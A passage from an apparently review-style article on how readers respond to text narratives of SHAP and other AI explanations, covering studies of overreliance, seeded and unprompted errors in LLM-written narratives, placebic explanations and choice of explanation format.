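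Text helped doctors judge their own answers. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with text, compared with 0.08 without AI. This is valuable even if the first diagnosis is no better, because a doctor who knows when to be unsure can ask a colleague or order a test. Among lay people, text weakened the link between confidence and accuracy when the AI was wrong.

In a student thesis by Orlowska, clinicians chose between sending COVID-19 patients home and keeping them in hospital, with help from an AI's predictions and three kinds of explanation, including SHAP. They followed the AI's prediction in 86 per cent of cases, although only 50 per cent of the predictions were right. They must therefore have followed at least 36 of every 50 wrong predictions (72 per cent), even if they followed every right one. This is weak evidence compared with a large controlled experiment,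 but it suggests that clinicians can rely too much on an AI even without a fluent narrative.

When doctors see an AI's explanation may matter as much as its format. In half of Xu and colleagues' sessions, doctors saw the AI's prediction and explanation before making their own diagnosis. This increased the share of deferential doctors most when the explanation was text, by 19 percentage points. Doctors who read the text first had no diagnosis of their own to compare it with, and had to form their opinion with the AI's reasons already in mind.

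## Whether readers notice when the explanation itself is wrong

A narrative can misreport the attribution even when the prediction is right. Here is the house narrative again, with three seeded errors:

> The model predicts a price of 250,000 dollars, which is 50,000 above its baseline. The riverside location adds the most, at 40,000, because families want to live near the local school. The size of the house adds 25,000 and its age adds 15,000.

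According to the SHAP values, size adds 40,000 and location adds 25,000, but the text reverses them. It also has age adding 15,000 when age subtracts that amount, and it includes a made-up school.

| Error | From the text alone | With the chart beside it | With outside knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed sign (age) | Yes, because the figures come to 280,000, not 250,000 | Yes, because the bar for age points left | Grounds for suspicion, but some old houses do fetch more |
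| Swapped order (location and size) | No, because the total stays the same | Yes, because the bar for size is longer | No |
| Invented reason (the school) | No | No, because the chart contains no reasons | Perhaps, if the reader knows the area |

Reversing a contribution's sign changes the total by twice the contribution. The figures here add up to 30,000 too much, so a careful reader could trace the mistake to the 15,000 for age. As with omissions, readers can only make this check if the narrative gives figures.

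Readers can check a narrative against the chart only if they know how to read the chart. In the loan example, positive values push the prediction towards "bad risk", so someone who thought a positive value favoured the applicant would reject a correct narrative.

An invented reason is the hardest error to catch. If the explanation cites a nearby school, a neighbour could check whether the school exists, but not whether the model considered it. A list of the model's inputs would be more useful, because it would contain size, location and age but nothing about schools.

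Readers may not find an unsupported reason suspicious, because they make up similar ones themselves. Participants in *Explanation Navigator* (2026) generally understood what an explanation showed. But when they wanted to know something it didn't cover, they drew an answer from their assumptions about how the explanation worked, and rarely concluded that the information was missing. Four, for example, used the sign and size of a feature's contribution to decide whether that feature should go up or down.

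One data scientist who commented on the stories by Martens and colleagues complained that a narrative was "postulating beyond the facts". That person had the SHAP plot and values alongside the text, so it was easy to see where the narrative went beyond them.

Outside knowledge can also mislead people. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), when people with feature-based explanations were right about whether to follow the AI, they had mostly used their own intuition or spotted a feature weight they disagreed with. But a few people rejected correct predictions because they disagreed with a weight. Similarly, if the house price model did add to the price for age, a buyer who believed that old houses are worth less could reject a faithful narrative.

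### Mistakes that narrators make unprompted

Language models make all of these mistakes even when no experimenter introduces them. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had five models explain 400 unfavourable decisions about borrowers, employees, students and law school applicants. Each narrative had to cover the three features with the largest SHAP values. The most accurate model, claude-sonnet-4-6, gave the right direction of the effect for 98.6 per cent of the features, and the least accurate, gpt-4o-mini, for 71.2 per cent. If the errors were independent, about 4 per cent of Claude's narratives and 64 per cent of gpt-4o-mini's would give the wrong direction for at least one feature.

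A low error rate per feature can still leave many narratives with at least one error. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, started from 100 narratives by DeepSeek-V3 that covered four features each. The narratives had the right sign for 95.8 per cent of features and the right value for 99.0 per cent, but the right rank for only 90.0 per cent, and 31 of the 100 contained at least one error. This overstates the model's usual error rate, because the researchers picked the worst of four sets to leave room for improvement. One of their examples, about a student's exam result, has a wrong value, a reversed sign and a swapped order.

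The errors follow a pattern that makes them harder to notice. In 86 per cent of the sign errors that Van den Bulck and colleagues found, the narrative presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision. They call such statements "plausible falsehoods". For example, having one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour, but gpt-4o-mini presented it as counting against them in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience goes with stability and commitment. When none of a student's top three features counted against them, two of the models presented favourable features as risks, and wrote that students who had never failed a class had "faced challenges in the past".

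Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they gave language models altered SHAP tables, some of which implied odd things about students. The models made the most errors about the number of classes a student had previously failed, and tended to replace the table's claims with more intuitive ones. The researchers suspect the models were "correcting" statements that seemed unreasonable.

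An experiment that seeds only odd-sounding errors in its explanations would make readers look better at catching mistakes than they are. Some readers will question a false statement that age adds 15,000 to a house's price, because it sounds odd. A real narrator is more likely to make the opposite mistake. Suppose the model adds to the price for age because the old houses in its data stand in a fashionable district. A narrator might follow the common assumption that old houses are cheaper and write that age lowers the price, which would sound more sensible than the truth.

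People are better placed to notice an error when the text gets a fact about them wrong. Van den Bulck and colleagues found that gpt-4o-mini sometimes replaced an employee's details with those most common among employees who had received a favourable decision. For employees with job offers from other companies, it wrote that they "have had limited external offers". The employee would know this was false, but a manager reading the same paragraph might not. Neither could tell from their own knowledge whether the prediction model had counted the offers for or against the employee.

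### Chest X-rays with imperfect explanations

*Fool Me Once?*, by Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, is the most thorough comparison of text and pictures when explanations are faulty. It tested 85 doctors and medical students who had all learned to read chest X-rays, though it was not aimed at specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays with help from an AI that suggested one finding per image, such as pneumonia, and was right 70 per cent of the time. They saw 20 X-rays with the suggestion alone, 20 with a saliency map (a heat map of the X-ray), 20 with a short text, and 20 with both. The order of the four displays was random, and participants believed that each display used a different AI.

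The AI's explanations already contained plenty of errors, so the researchers didn't add any. Three radiologists rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how much correct clinical information it contained, and the team chose X-rays whose explanations covered the whole scale. A correct suggestion could have a poor explanation. An explanation could also be good when the suggestion was wrong, for instance if the AI accurately described real features of the X-ray but drew the wrong conclusion from them.

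Across all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ reliably between the four displays. The differences appeared when the researchers separated right suggestions from wrong ones:

| Accuracy with text alone, in percentage points | Compared with the map alone | Compared with text and map |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | −6.2 | −7.3 |
| AI right, but its explanation comparatively poor | +6.6 | +5.7 |

Adding the map to the text improved accuracy by 7.3 points when the AI was wrong, but lowered it by 5.7 points when the AI was right and its explanation was poor. Participants agreed with the AI 67.3 per cent of the time when they had only the text, compared with an average of 63.8 per cent for the other displays. Text did the most harm when the AI was wrong but its explanation was mostly correct. People were then 10.1 per cent more likely to agree with the AI than when they had no explanation.

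There is some evidence that the map did more than make people more cautious. When the explanation and the suggestion were both good or both bad, Kayser and colleagues found that people did best with the text and map together. They were 7.1 points more accurate than with text alone, 6.3 points more than with no explanation and 4.5 points more than with the map alone. A general increase in caution would have helped with the wrong suggestions but hurt with the right ones.

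In the remaining cases, where a good explanation supported a wrong suggestion or a poor one supported a right suggestion, people would have been better off with no explanation. A doctor who spots a real mistake in the explanation of a correct diagnosis may reject the diagnosis too. The usefulness of noticing faulty explanations therefore depends on how often they accompany faulty predictions. In this study, explanations of wrong suggestions generally contained much less correct information than explanations of right ones.

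The quality of the explanation affected people's decisions less with text than with maps. This is the study's best evidence that errors in prose are harder to notice, but it is indirect because participants weren't asked to flag faulty explanations. The ratings also aren't comparable between formats, because a text contains more specific claims than a map and so can include more correct information and more mistakes.

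Participants didn't see the text as a risk. They ranked the AI with text first on average and the one with maps last, behind the AI with no explanation. They also thought the AI with maps was 17 per cent less accurate than the one with text, though the same classifier made all the predictions.

### Two formats that can disagree

In *Fool Me Once?*, the AI wrote the text from the X-ray and the predicted finding, after training on sentences from radiology reports, while a separate method produced the saliency map. When the two disagreed, either or both could be wrong. A SHAP narrative is supposed to repeat what its chart shows, so if they disagree about the sign of a feature's contribution or the order of the features, the narrative is wrong. A chart should therefore be a better check on its own narrative than a saliency map is on an independent text.

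*AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes earlier research in which people were more likely to question an AI's decision when its visual and written explanations conflicted. If both were wrong, they could doubly mislead people, and misleading visual cues were often more persuasive than errors in the text. Someone who read that the riverside location added 25,000 dollars and then saw a bar showing the same amount might feel surer of the figure, although the bar added no evidence.

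Later experiments have not settled whether a picture protects people from a misleading text. Xu and colleagues' skin experiment also found that text did the most harm when the AI was wrong, but no group saw text and a heat map together. In Naiseh and colleagues' experiment, adding a narrative to a heat map led people to accept more wrong predictions. In the chest X-ray study, however, accuracy when the AI was wrong was about one point higher with both text and map than with the map alone. The clinicians may have known enough to check the text against the X-ray, whereas participants in Naiseh and colleagues' experiment had to identify dog breeds. The difference could also be due to how the two teams produced their texts.

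### Deliberately wrong explanations

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarises three experiments in which other researchers deliberately made explanations wrong. Morrison and colleagues asked people to identify birds with the help of an AI whose explanations were sometimes incorrect or misleading. The incorrect explanations made people less accurate, especially non-experts. Spitzer and colleagues found that incorrect texts about architectural styles also left people worse at the task when they later did it without the AI. Cabitza and colleagues reported similar harm from inconsistent texts about logic puzzles.

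This harm would have been smaller if everyone had noticed the errors and ignored the explanations. But the experiments measured how many answers people got right, not how many errors they caught. Participants could also examine the bird, the building or the puzzle themselves, whereas a borrower can't examine a credit model to see how it treated her savings.

Baer and colleagues removed this kind of help. Their 200 participants saw wavy lines that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, depending on whether the line contained a certain peak or a certain dip. The rest of each line rose and fell about as much, so the peak or dip was hard to find without the coloured highlighting that served as an explanation. For one group, the highlighting covered exactly the right part of the line. For the others, the researchers moved it sideways so that only 85, 70 or 55 per cent of it was in the right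 place. Participants practised on 20 lines, learning the AI's answer after each, and then predicted its answers for 20 more.

| Highlighting in the right place | Correct predictions | People who could describe the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50 per cent, so people with the two worst versions learned almost nothing. The difference between 100 and 85 per cent could be due to chance or reflect a real loss, so it would be unwise to assume that readers can cope with small errors in an attribution.

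Participants' ratings of the explanations correlated with how accurately they predicted the AI only when the highlighting was fully correct. When it was faulty, participants who felt they understood the AI were no more likely to predict it correctly than those who did not. The highlighting was a visual explanation with no narrative, which shows that charts do not by themselves protect readers from errors in the explanation.

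In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), people worked with a highly accurate classifier that had either truthful or random explanations. They reported similar levels of trust in both cases, but followed the classifier's recommendations more often when the explanations were truthful. The quality of the explanations apparently affected their behaviour in a way that the trust ratings did not capture.

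### Made-up reasons at the Eurovision Song Contest

*My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) tested whether plausible but baseless explanations, which it calls bogus explanations, make people follow an AI more, as they should if fluent text is persuasive by itself. Eighty people guessed whether each of ten old Eurovision songs had come first or last. They then saw the guesses of an AI that supposedly knew only the artist, the country and the lyrics, and could change their answers. In fact, the researchers had set the AI's guesses so that half were wrong.

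Forty of the participants also read a reason for each prediction. The researchers produced these reasons by picking a line of the lyrics at random, telling ChatGPT that this line had influenced the prediction most, and asking it to explain why. One explanation praised a song's "sense of determination and perseverance" and also mentioned the singer's emotive delivery and the upbeat tempo, which the AI had no information about.

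Seven of the 40 people given explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with ten of the 40 without. Yet the group with explanations reported more trust in the AI, with a median of −0.22 against −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2, but tended to be more pessimistic about its chances of picking the next Eurovision winner.

These results count against the idea that a plausible text always persuades people, but they are weak evidence that it puts them off. The differences in how willing people were to switch were not statistically significant, and only 31 of the 80 people completed the trust questionnaire. Before seeing any explanation, the group with explanations had also taken longer over their first guesses and got more of them right (70 per cent against 63), so they had less reason to switch. In both groups, people changed their answer in only about 8 per cent of the cases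 where the AI disagreed with them, perhaps because they had already committed themselves and were hard to persuade by any means.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2026 study by Spillner and colleagues again found that the trust people report does not always match how much they rely on the AI.

Nobody who commented on the bogus explanations pointed out that they mentioned things the AI couldn't have known. Of the 23 people who answered questions about the explanations, ten called them plausible to some degree, two called them implausible, and another five found them plausible but thought the AI had too little information to judge a song. A few listed invented details, such as the melody or the instruments, as part of the basis for the AI's answers.

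One participant noticed that the explanations contradicted each other, although each seemed plausible on its own. A bank employee who reads dozens of narratives a week might similarly notice, for example, that short employment counts against one applicant and in favour of another. An applicant who gets a single letter can't make that comparison. Such a difference would be a reason to check but not proof of an error, because features interact and SHAP values can legitimately differ in this way.

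False reasons may also be more persuasive when they are one-sided. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants judged whether an AI's answers were correct. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was very high when the explanation gave only the merits of the answer, and lowest when it gave both merits and demerits. In a SHAP narrative, the contributions that go against the prediction could serve as the demerits. But the most common sign error that Van den Bulck and colleagues found turns these contributions into support for the decision.

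### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have put deliberate errors into narratives of SHAP values or similar attributions and tested whether readers catch them more or less often than the same errors in a chart or table. Existing studies provide indirect evidence on parts of this comparison, and the evidence is better for some parts than for others.

The Eurovision study is the best substitute for a direct test of whether readers notice invented reasons. It suggests that people who aren't looking for unsupported claims mostly miss them, even when they know what information the AI had. Whether a warning would help is unknown. Comparing against a group that saw charts would add little, since a SHAP chart gives no reasons that could be invented.

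The experiments with birds, buildings and puzzles show that wrong explanations can harm people's decisions. But we can't use them to predict how many people would notice a reversed sign in a SHAP narrative, such as a statement that age raised a prediction when it actually lowered it, because participants could check the explanation against the bird, building or puzzle it described. Readers of a SHAP narrative have to rely on the numbers, which many narratives leave out.

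There seems to be no evidence on whether readers notice when an explanation puts the factors in the wrong order of importance. This error could do harm even though the prediction and the total stay the same. An applicant who reads that her savings counted most against her, when her recent borrowing did, may work on the wrong thing. Some participants in *Explanation Navigator* read contributions as advice in this way.

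The chest X-ray study is the best reason to expect that a chart beside the text would help, but how much it helps will depend on whether people compare the two. The clinicians took 42.8 seconds per X-ray with the text alone and 43.1 seconds with the text and the map, so any comparison they made must have been quick. A glance may be enough to take in one coloured area on an X-ray. Checking the sign and rank of even four features against a bar chart takes longer, and readers with no reason to doubt the text may not do it.

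## Whether the content of the text matters or only its presence

Just having a narrative may reassure readers who don't check it. A placebo test can show whether this happens. One group gets the right narrative, another gets a text that can't help with the case, and a third gets no text. If only the right narrative improves people's answers, they must have used its content. If the useless text raises their confidence as much as the right one, the content probably wasn't the reason for the increase.

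The useless text can be empty or wrong. For our house, an empty text might be "The model predicts 250,000 dollars because this figure follows from the details of the property", and a wrong one would be a narrative about a different house. The two placebos may give different results, because a narrative about another house can mislead readers, while an empty text leaves them no worse informed.

### Excuses at a photocopier

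The idea that an empty explanation can work as well as a real one comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) describe the experiment in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. A researcher asked 120 people at a library photocopier for permission to go first, giving either no reason, a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or one that explained nothing ("because I have to make copies"). When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60 per cent agreed without a reason, 94 per cent with the real reason and 93 per cent with the empty one.

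Langer and colleagues proposed that people accept an uninformative reason for a small inconvenience, and think about its content only when something prompts them to. If so, a loan officer deciding on a large loan should be harder to satisfy with an empty explanation than someone waiting to copy a page. The blog post *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) counted 1,514 citations of the study, some in applied journals that repeat the result without question, but the finding is less settled than this suggests. Folkes used the same set-up in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), and people in the first of the four studies complied less often when given some reasons than when given others, so they were apparently paying attention to the content.

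### Placebic explanations from an AI

Eiband and colleagues believed they were the first to test placebic explanations, which give no useful information, with an AI. Thirty people, all with a background in computing, used a mock-up of a meal-planning app. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw placebic ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm", and ten saw real ones. On a five-point scale, median agreement with "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" was 3 without explanations, 4 with placebic ones and 5 with real ones. On the other four statements about trust, median agreement was 4 with both placebic and real explanations.

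The app recommended a salad for lunch. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, compared with four people in each of the other groups. With ten people in a group, chance would produce a split of four to none about 9 per cent of the time. The placebic text also had some content. It said that people would "reach the best result with the recommendation", which is a reason to choose the salad, and all four people in that group who chose it said they wanted the best result for the mother.

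Two larger experiments tested what people learned. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), 189 people practised choosing the best age for someone to start drawing Social Security, the American state pension. They all did ten practice cases and saw the right answer after each one. One group also read a placebic text, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual". Another group read a useful text, for example that a person with a long lifespan should file later to get higher monthly payments. Everyone then did ten more cases without help.

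*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes an earlier experiment that taught chess tactics. During practice, an AI recommended moves and added "This move is the most advantageous", a useful remark such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn", or nothing. People scored higher when they solved a puzzle quickly and in few moves.

| Text during practice | Pension test, average error in years | Chess score in practice | Chess score in the test |
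|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.87 | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Placebic | 3.05 | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Useful | 2.52 | 0.126 | 0.129 |

In both tests, people who read the useful text did significantly better than those who read the placebic one. Their advantage over people who read nothing was smaller and not significant, except in the bonus payments for accuracy in the pension test. In chess, the placebic group had the best scores while the AI was recommending moves and the worst once it stopped. The researchers suspect that the placebic text gave people confidence but no knowledge. However, they discarded 163 of the 371 attempts at test puzzles because people had not finished them, had taken too long or had made too many mistakes.

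The content of the text clearly mattered for learning. Shymanski and colleagues also report that people found the placebic and useful explanations equally satisfying, but only one of their three ratings supports this. Satisfaction with the AI agent differed by less than half a point on a seven-point scale. People tended to rate the useful text as more helpful (p = 0.09), but the data were too imprecise to show whether the ratings differed or were equal. People were no more satisfied with placebic text than with no text in either experiment. The ratings were a poor guide to the quality of the explanations, but they provide no evidence that people are pleased just to have something to read.

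Results on trust are mixed. In *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations* (2022), people moved their answers further towards the AI's when it gave an explanation, whether or not the explanation was good, but those working with a poor AI were more sensitive to the explanation's quality. Shymanski and colleagues cite two studies of placebic explanations. In one, by Pias and colleagues, these strongly increased agreement with an AI. In the other, by Liu, they raised trust only when people thought they came from a human.

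Other studies found that content mattered. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), participants underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human. *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024) found that false explanations lowered trust in one of the settings tested. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), adding explanations to a language model's plans did not significantly raise trust. People seem to accept an empty text most readily when the AI gives them no other reason for doubt.

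### Language models in place of readers

None of these experiments used narratives of SHAP values. Lukassen and colleagues did in *Quality Without Usefulness*, but their readers were language models. A forecasting model predicted a French household's electricity use for each of 60 weeks. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote a narrative about every forecast, based on the inputs, the SHAP values and figures for the forecasting model's usual error. The same two language models then acted as the readers and were told to answer like someone with a limited background in machine learning. In five experiments, they made 2,730 judgments and rated their confidence in each from 1 to 5.

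The researchers chose a method of writing narratives that had scored highly for quality in an earlier study, *From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026). Language models also gave those scores, which hardly depended on whether the text explained anything. Texts based on SHAP values averaged 4.28 out of 5, and texts written without attributions averaged 4.24. The texts without attributions even scored higher for helpfulness.

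The table compares judgments made with and without a narrative. Readers had the inputs and SHAP values in both cases.

| Task | Accuracy without narrative | Accuracy with narrative | Confidence without | Confidence with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far off the forecast is | 41.7% | 39.2% | 3.81 | 3.92 |
| The same, as a placebo test | 45.0% | 47.9% (wrong week's narrative: 45.8%) | 3.81 | 3.95 (wrong week's: 3.90) |
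| Predict how the forecast would change if three inputs changed | 53.3% | 57.9% | 3.97 | 4.00 |
| Estimate a new forecast's error after five worked examples, with or without narratives | 36.4% | 40.5% | 3.57 | 3.57 |
| Judge whether a forecast is reliable, normal weeks | 95.0% | 98.3% | 3.98 | 3.99 |
| The same, abnormal weeks | 30.0% | 15.0% | 3.82 | 3.89 |

Lukassen and colleagues conclude that narratives improved accuracy on none of the five tasks. No improvement was statistically significant, but that doesn't show there was none. For the task with three changed inputs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds of a right answer with the narrative runs from 21 per cent lower than without it to 2.4 times as high. The researchers also calculated the probability that each effect was too small to matter. They would have accepted a probability of 95 per cent as evidence of no real effect,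 but the probabilities were between 13 and 45 per cent.

Estimating the error was also a poor test of a narrative, because the numbers that the narrative restates did not clearly improve the estimates. Readers had to choose between small, medium, large and very large, and the right answer was "medium" for 29 of the 60 weeks. A reader who always said "medium" would have scored 48.3 per cent, more than the language models scored with any combination of information. With only the forecast and its inputs, the models scored 35.8 per cent. Adding the SHAP values and the figures on past errors raised this to 41.7 per cent, a gain that could be due to chance.

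The apparent fall in the first row comes from how the researchers scored unreadable replies. They counted a reply as wrong if their software couldn't read an answer in it, which happened more often with a narrative (38 of 240 replies) than without one (13 of 120). All the replies with no readable confidence rating were scored as wrong. Among the rest, accuracy is 46.5 per cent with the narrative and 46.7 per cent without it.

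### A narrative about the wrong week

According to the paper, the presence of text raises confidence, whatever the text contains. The first experiment offers little support for this. Confidence among wrong answers rose from 3.46 with only the forecast and inputs to 3.83 with the SHAP values and error figures, and to 3.90 when the narrative was included too. The narrative's own effect on confidence was not significant (p = 0.62).

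The claim therefore depends on the placebo test, in which some readers got a narrative about a different week. The right narrative raised average confidence by 0.14 points (p = 0.002). The wrong one raised it by 0.09, a borderline result (p = 0.051), and the difference between the two could be due to chance (p = 0.12). These results are consistent with only the presence of text mattering, but also with the right text having twice the effect of the wrong one.

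The two language models also behaved differently:

| Average confidence | No narrative | Right narrative | Wrong week's narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.62 | 3.90 | 3.71 |
| GPT-4o | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.09 |

Only DeepSeek-R1 became more confident with the right narrative. The wrong narrative raised its confidence only a third as much, which looks like a response to content. GPT-4o became more confident only with the wrong narrative. The averages for right and wrong narratives are similar, but they combine these two different patterns, and the numbers are too small to conclude much from either. Both models chose a confidence of 4 most of the time, in 507 of the 600 judgments overall.

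The wrong narratives still contained some relevant content. The writer had to explain how much confidence a reader could place in the forecast, and the prompt included the same error figures for every week. The sample narrative in the paper ends with the advice that "You can reasonably trust the prediction", give or take 25 kilowatt-hours. The household used 33 kilowatt-hours more than forecast. A narrative about another week would probably contain similar reassurance and the same error figures. If it raised confidence, the reader may have absorbed the information about the model and ignored the details about the week.

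An empty text would have been a cleaner placebo than a narrative from the wrong week. Shymanski and colleagues argue that random, misleading or false explanations are a separate category and generally unsuitable as a baseline. Testing a wrong week's narrative is still useful because it shows whether readers notice that the text doesn't match the case. The figures in the text contradicted the ones beside it, which should have made these readers less confident, but on average their confidence didn't fall.

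### Faithful accounts of abnormal data

The clearest result comes from the last experiment, in which the researchers replaced the household's recent electricity use with extreme values, abnormally low for the cold season and abnormally high for the warm one. They reran the forecasting model, calculated new SHAP values and had new narratives written about them. Nobody should have relied on the resulting forecasts. Readers flagged 30 per cent of them as unreliable without a narrative, but only 15 per cent with one.

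Lukassen and colleagues had expected a language model to apply the fact that a house near Paris uses more electricity in winter and flag the anomaly. Instead, the narratives presented the misleading contributions as if they made sense. The researchers call this rationalisation and suggest that it hid the problem from the reader.

Again, most of the result comes from one model, DeepSeek-R1, whose detection rate fell from 55 to 29 per cent. GPT-4o's rate could not fall much, because it flagged only 5 per cent of the abnormal forecasts without a narrative. With one, it flagged 0.8 per cent.

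False alarms also fell, from 5.0 to 1.7 per cent of normal weeks. The narratives made readers less suspicious in general, but didn't clearly make them worse at telling normal weeks from abnormal ones. For DeepSeek-R1, d′, a standard measure of that ability that combines the hit and false-alarm rates, fell only from about 1.4 to 1.3. If fewer than about 18 per cent of weeks were abnormal, the narratives would raise overall accuracy. But that gain is of little use to anyone who wants to know when a model has stopped working, because they need to catch the abnormal weeks.

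This experiment needed a placebo group more than the others did, but it had none. A group given a narrative about a different, normal week would have shown whether the presence of reassuring text was enough to halve detection. If detection hadn't halved in that group, the rationalisation account would be much stronger.

### Why text might reassure people

Lukassen and colleagues tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which don't skim, get tired or feel embarrassed about not understanding a chart. They accept that their results are only analogous to human behaviour. They guess that people may be more easily swayed by fluent text than the models were, and call for tests with people. The existing evidence from people is stronger for some of the explanations researchers have proposed than for others.

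Readers may treat fluency as a sign of credibility. This proposal draws on the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a theory of persuasion in which people who lack the motivation or ability to weigh an argument rely on surface features such as how well it reads. The photocopier experiment and the meal-planning app fit this account. So does the finding by Truss and colleagues that text beside a chart raised perceived understanding, although most people can't have read all of the text.

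But the bogus explanations of Eurovision songs were fluent and did not make people switch to the AI's answer more often. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, the plain narratives had a clearer effect on reliance than the most elaborate ones. None of these studies varied fluency alone. A direct test would present the same facts in smooth and in clumsy sentences and measure whether people accept more wrong predictions with the smooth version.

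Another is the illusion of understanding, in which an explanation makes people feel they have grasped more than they have. The human evidence for this is better. According to Shymanski and colleagues, Chromik and colleagues (2021) showed people explanations of single predictions and asked them to rate their own understanding before and after a test of it. Ratings fell after the test, which suggests that people had overestimated their understanding. The effect was strongest among people who didn't know the subject. However, charts can mislead people in a similar way, as the bar chart did in the study by Xuan and colleagues. No experiment appears to have compared the drop in ratings between narratives and charts, so it is unknown whether narratives produce a stronger illusion.

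Rationalisation of odd inputs has the least evidence from studies with people. The closest is the skin experiment by Xu and colleagues, where the text could make a wrong diagnosis look reasonable. But the skin pictures were ambiguous, while the electricity data were plainly out of season. A homeowner who saw a January forecast based on almost no recent electricity use might immediately suspect a broken meter, regardless of the text beside it.

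## Choosing, combining and testing formats for a given use

A bank that wants to explain its loan predictions has to pick a format before researchers have settled these questions. The evidence so far supports a five-step procedure, though it supports some steps much more strongly than others.

### Step 1: Name the reader's task

Readers use explanations for at least four purposes, and one display is unlikely to suit them all:

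| The reader wants to | Start with | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the sizes of contributions | A chart, or a table if exact figures matter | Indirect, from research on charts in general |
| Grasp why one case came out as it did | A chart with a short text | Moderate, mainly from the loan survey, where stories helped people choose a summary |
| Decide whether to accept a prediction | A chart with a short text, after testing | Fairly strong that text can increase overreliance, weak on how to prevent it |
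| Audit the model or its explanations | The full table and a chart | Weak, because no experiment has compared formats for this task |

There is good evidence that the task matters. In the food experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, which of the two explanations people preferred depended on whether they were predicting the AI's output or making the decision themselves. Comprehension scores also depended on what people were asked.

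The choice of format also depends on the kind of fact being explained. *Multimodal Explanations* (2018), an early study of AI systems that explain their answers about pictures, describes a system that could easily point to the part of a photograph that showed someone leaning, but whose sentence about it was correct and uninformative. However, a sentence explained why the weather counted as cloudy, while pointing at patches of sky did not.

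### Step 2: Choose a chart, a text or both

For most readers, a chart with a short text is the most sensible starting point, though the evidence for this is moderate at best. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of experiments with users, notes that there is little research on when and how to combine formats.

*Understanding the Role of Explanation Modality in AI-assisted Decision-making* (Robbemond, Inel and Gadiraju, 2022) compared more combinations of formats than most studies. Its 375 participants each rated the credibility of four online claims from 1 to 100. A rating counted as correct if it fell in the same quarter of the scale as the claim's true label. Five of the six groups had help from an AI, which explained its assessment with the probability that the claim was true, the number of articles for and against it, and the average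 credibility of the sources.

| Explanation | People | Correct ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None (no AI) | 80 | 34.1% |
| Graphics | 57 | 38.6% |
| Text | 62 | 47.2% |
| Graphics and text | 61 | 49.6% |
| Graphics and audio | 57 | 55.3% |
| Audio | 58 | 55.6% |

Adding text to the graphics raised accuracy by 11 points, while adding graphics to the text raised it by only 2.4, which could easily be due to chance. The 8.6-point difference between text alone and graphics alone is also uncertain, because even a simple test that treats all 476 ratings in those two groups as independent gives a p-value of about 0.06.

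The AI was right about every claim, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a display helped people think or persuaded them to agree. The text began with the AI's verdict in words ("The system believes this claim to be..."), while the graphics were two bar charts and a pie chart. No group saw the verdict without an explanation, so the verdict may have helped more than the reasons did. Trust ratings didn't differ reliably between the groups.

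The better reason for combining formats is that readers can check the text against the chart. The combined display for chest X-rays seemed to help in this way when the AI was wrong. *XAIR* (2023), a set of guidelines for augmented reality, recommends text as the main format, with graphics only if they are easy to understand. That makes sense for someone glancing at a headset display, but a loan officer working at a desk has time to read a bar chart.

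Users' preferences are a poor basis for choosing a format. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), 30 people liked explanations in words best but made more consecutive mistakes with them than with decision trees, though the words were faster to use. Robbemond and colleagues cite a study by Szymanski and colleagues in which people preferred graphics but did better with text. The best format may also depend on the user's experience and openness, according to *Examining Interactions Between User Characteristics and Explanation Modalities on Inducing Complementarity*.

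If the task is to accept or reject a prediction, changing the format may not help much. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), neither textual nor visual explanations significantly improved people's ability to follow the AI when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong, but having the AI ask them questions did.

### What the extra text costs

The effect of added text on the time people take varies so much between studies that a bank would have to measure it for itself. In the main experiment by Truss and colleagues, adding text increased the median time for five of the seven charts, by at most 16 per cent. For the marked-up biography, which took people about a minute to read without the text, the time fell by 29 per cent. In their earlier round with GPT-4o, every chart took 80 to 158 per cent longer with text.

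Readers may take longer when text replaces a chart than when text is added to it. *Accessible Text Descriptions for UpSet Plots* (2025) tested descriptions of charts that show how several sets overlap, but did not involve AI predictions. People took 2 minutes 45 seconds on average with the text alone and 2 minutes 3 seconds with the chart alone. They were also slower with the text alone than with both together, and one participant said that checking the chart against the text took a little longer but made the result more certain.

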